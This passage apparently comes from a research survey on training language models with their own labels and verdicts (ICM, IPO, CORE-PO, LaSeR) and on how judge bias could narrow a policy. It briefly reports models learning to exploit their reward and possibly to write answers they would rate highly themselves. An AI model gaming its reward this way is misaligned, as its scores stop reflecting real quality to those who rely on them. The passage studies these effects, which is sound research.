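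In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, labeled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on high-quality human labels, then graded both assistants with a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants had about equal average scores, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

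For this experiment, Wen and colleagues used a faster version of ICM. It fine-tunes the model on most of the labeled items, then uses the fine-tuned model to relabel the rest. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to match. This amounts to self-likelihood weighting applied to verdicts.

On two difficult test sets, one in mathematics, most of the reward models did little better than chance, but the one that combined Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels was right 66 percent of the time. The human labels therefore seem to have helped it with hard problems in a way that the model's own labels did not.

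Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as better. ICM did no better than random guessing. It can draw out a standard that the model already associates with the task, but not one that exists only in someone else's preferences.

The validity of a proof is less arbitrary than a taste for the sun, and a model might have a general notion of validity that covers unfamiliar methods. If so, ICM could label unusual proofs correctly. But if the model mostly judges proofs by how much they resemble a textbook, ICM has no source for a better standard.

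### Simpler methods and failed reproductions

Later work suggests that these tasks are easier than they look. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) left out mutual predictability and tried simpler ingredients of ICM, such as examples with random labels, the consistency rule, and repeated labeling, with each round's answers used as examples in the next. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on the model's first guesses after removing contradictions worked almost as well as training on true labels. A commenter on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* likewise found while replicating ICM that consistency seemed to matter much more than expected.

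Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that the consistency rule can give away answers on TruthfulQA. If several contradictory answers to one question must share a label, and one is obviously false, then the others are false too.

In a run of the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 items. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs. Without true labels, a developer would not know when to stop the search.

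Training on labels that keep changing can also fail. When Shrivastava and colleagues used larger training sets and let the model relabel the data between updates, some judges collapsed to about 50–55 percent accuracy within one or two passes. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse, as it did when Shafayat and colleagues trained policies on votes. But the judges still didn't improve when trained on the larger sets with fixed labels, whereas they improved by about 10 points with true labels.

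### When another feature is easier to see than truth

A labeling can be perfectly coherent and still follow the wrong rule. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests in which a method could follow some other feature instead of the truth. They tested prompting methods and linear probes, which read a verdict from a direction in the model's internal activations. They did not test ICM, but they included repeated labeling as a substitute that requires less compute.

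In the mathematics tests, Llama 3.1 8B judged which of two GSM8K solutions was correct. Canavan and colleagues added a distracting feature to one of the two, chosen at random.

| Feature | Change to the problem | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt mentions a professor who gave the same answer | Accuracy falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and periods | Accuracy changes by less than 5 points |
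| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Accuracy changes by less than 2 points |

Changes in punctuation and tense distorted the verdicts only slightly, which is encouraging for oddly written solutions. The tests did not include unfamiliar methods, which could affect the verdicts more than an unfamiliar tense does.

The effects were larger with natural text, where the wording of the prompt did not reliably determine what the judge measured. One dataset labeled political statements separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated. Every method mostly judged leaning correctly when prompted to, but almost every method still produced verdicts that agreed better with leaning when prompted to judge accuracy. Similarly, when prompted to judge whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, most methods produced verdicts that tracked toxicity at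 least as closely as explicitness.

The methods' confidence did not reveal the problem either. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they report that repeated labeling eventually marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

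Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the training set. Two kinds of unsupervised probe worked at least as well as usual when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was correct. That could be a problem for a judge that learns from an improving policy, because more and more of the solutions it sees will be correct.

One of the two remedies they tried was to combine 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble. In one version, each probe counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations avoided confusing accuracy with political leaning, but ensembles did not solve the problem with news comments. This kind of ensemble follows whatever signal most of its members share, so it helps only if that signal is the truth.

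The other remedy was to train partly on an easy task with known answers, such as comparing the sizes of numbers. These labels can steer a probe toward truth and away from politics or tone, and a probe trained only on them is unaffected by an unbalanced set of hard problems. But success on the easy task did not reliably carry over to harder ones, and combining the two remedies was also unreliable.

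### Rewarding the probability of "Yes"

A model's verdicts can also be used to train the way it answers. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a model write four answers to each prompt, then asked it whether each answer was suitable and recorded the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They labelled the answer with the highest probability as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

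In one example, a correct Fibonacci program got a "Yes" probability of 0.67, and a version with one wrong line got 0.35. The score is the probability of a one-word verdict, not the likelihood of the program itself, so a surprising program can get a high score. The method becomes a form of self-likelihood weighting only to the extent that familiar text gets more favorable verdicts.

The method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks to 54.4 percent. The paper gives the starting average as 53.5, but the five scores it lists average 50.8, so the gain is about 3.5 points. More than half of the gain comes from AlpacaEval, where another language model picks the better answer. Training on a separate reward model's preferences gave an average of 53.1 percent.

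The verdicts depended heavily on how the question was phrased. Garg, Singh and colleagues wrote a different question for each kind of task. When they used a question meant for another task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at picking the better of two mathematics answers fell from 56 to 21 percent, where random guessing would score 50. The model was systematically preferring worse answers, and training on those preferences would have taught the policy to favor such answers too.

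*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar score to reasoning. Its method, CORE-PO, asks the model whether a chain of reasoning is correct and records the probability it assigns to "true" (P(True)). CORE-PO multiplies this by the model's confidence in the final answer and uses DPO to favor the solutions with the highest product. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with training on majority votes for comparison.

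| Training | ARC | GPQA | Hardest MATH problems | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 32.4 | 22.6 | 7.2 |
| Majority votes | 86.0 | 33.7 | 25.1 | 8.3 |
| CORE-PO | 87.5 | 35.5 | 24.6 | 18.8 |

The training did not include Game of 24, the task of determining whether four given numbers can be combined to make 24, so the large gain on it shows some transfer to new tasks.

P(True) can also catch reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. A stronger model judged 79.2 percent of the untrained model's chains of reasoning to be correct on ARC, a multiple-choice science test. Training that rewarded only correct final answers lowered this to 73.6 percent, as the model started to discuss every option at length and made mistakes along the way. Adding the model's own verdicts, measured by P(True), to the reward raised the share to 81.9 percent.

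But when CORE-PO used no true answers, the model's average confidence in its reasoning on ARC rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of correct reasoning rose only from 79.2 to 81.5 percent. The gap between them grew from about 5 points to about 13. The model may have become a more lenient judge, or it may have learned to write solutions it would already have rated highly. Scoring one fixed set of solutions before and after training would distinguish the two. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence could reinforce wrong reasoning.

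### Self-rewarding models and drift

These methods grew out of self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The same model writes several answers and scores each out of 5 using a rubric. The scores determine the preference pairs for DPO, and the process can repeat with the updated model.

Garg, Singh and colleagues argue that this process improves the answers but leaves the judging unchanged. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, addresses this by training the judging as well. In their comparison, self-rewarding lowered Mistral's average from 50.8 to 48.0 percent. Both answers often got the same score under the rubric, so the model had little to learn from. The comparison covered only one round on small models, so it doesn't show what happens over many rounds.

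The model's judging may also change, because its answers and verdicts come from the same parameters. Training on either can improve or worsen the other. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that self-play methods stop improving or get worse after entropy collapses and models learn to exploit the reward.

Their remedy combines many model-made labels with a small set of human ones. It estimates the model's bias from the difference between the updates that the human labels and the model's labels would cause on the human-labeled pairs. The best share of this bias to correct is B²/(B² + S/n), where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human labels and S measures the noise. The method therefore corrects little of a small bias when the estimate is noisy.

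That is sensible for average performance but offers little protection to rare cases. If a judge is biased on only 1 percent of pairs, B is about a hundredth of what it would be if the same bias affected every pair, and B² is about a ten-thousandth. The method would therefore leave nearly all of that bias in place. With 200 human labels, only about two would concern the affected pairs.

### Scores tied to checked answers

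A model can learn to score itself without relying on its own opinion. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. At the end of each solution, they read the log-probability of a reserved token that the model never uses in ordinary text. For two of their three models, the score is 0.1 × (log-probability + 23), so a log-probability of −23 scores 0 and one of −13 scores 1. Training moves the score toward 1 when a program finds the final answer correct and toward 0 when it doesn't. Even at a score of 1, the token's probability is only about 2 in a million, so the scoring hardly affects the text the model writes.

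The model's self-score also makes up a tenth of the training signal for its answers, and the answer check supplies the rest. If the model approves of its own mistakes, the check pushes the score back down. ICM, IPO and CORE-PO without true answers lack this correction.

The table gives averages over up to five mathematics benchmarks. The judging score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on the model's own correct solutions and one on its own incorrect solutions, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

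| Starting model | Measure | Before | GRPO | LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | Right answers | 2.0 | 30.8 | 32.8 |
| | Judging score | 15.7 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers | 14.8 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| | Judging score | 32.9 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Right answers | 44.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| | Judging score | 43.3 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The GRPO column shows that training only a model's answers can also change how it judges. Two models became much better judges of their own work. The third, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, became a slightly worse judge even though its answers improved. Each version judged its own new solutions, so some of the change may come from differences in the solutions rather than in the judging.

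A judge can have a high average score and still be unfair to unusual solutions. Suppose 5 percent of correct solutions use an unusual method. A judge that rejects all of them but accepts 84 percent of the others would still accept about 80 percent of correct solutions overall. The answer check counters this bias whenever the policy produces an unusual solution with the right answer, but it can't do so for solutions the policy no longer produces.

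### How a judge and a policy could narrow each other

If a judge scores unusual correct solutions slightly too low, the policy learns to produce fewer of them. The next judge is trained on the policy's output, so it has fewer examples of them to learn from and may score them even lower, which leads the policy to produce fewer still.

A policy loses unusual correct solutions faster if its judge also narrows during training. Suppose an unusual route starts as 20 percent of the policy's correct solutions, and the judge's scores multiply its odds against the usual route by 0.9 in each round. After five rounds, its share is 13 percent. If the judge narrows so that the factor falls by 0.1 each round, from 0.9 in the first to 0.5 in the fifth, the share ends below 4 percent.

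The evidence supports some links in this loop better than others.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A judge trained on its own labels can shape a policy | Observed | The Claude assistant of Wen and colleagues |
| Training a policy can change the same model's judging | Observed, in both directions | The GRPO runs of Yang, Liu and colleagues |
| A judge can get worse by training on its own changing labels | Observed | The relabeling runs of Shrivastava and colleagues |
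| A judge scores unusual correct reasoning too low | Uncertain | Judges' modest preference for familiar text |
| A narrower policy makes the next judge narrower | Inferred | None of these experiments isolates it |
| The two effects strengthen each other over many rounds | Inferred | The arithmetic above |

The loop could also make unusual solutions more common instead of rarer. Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, so a judge may recognize a valid argument that the policy seldom writes. If one of four sampled solutions is unusual and the judge gives it the highest probability of "Yes", DPO makes that solution more likely. The effect depends on whether the judge makes larger errors on unusual solutions than on usual ones, which overall accuracy does not show.

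To test directly whether training on its own labels narrows a judge, researchers could have it score the same familiar and unusual proofs before and after training. The measurements by Jang and colleagues and by Yang, Liu and colleagues come close, but they use the model's changing output and do not sort it by method. To test for mutual reinforcement, researchers could run the loop with both the judge and the policy learning, with only the judge learning, with only the policy learning, and with both frozen. If the judge and the policy narrow each other, unusual correct solutions should become rarer when both learn than would be expected from the combined effects of the two single-learner runs.
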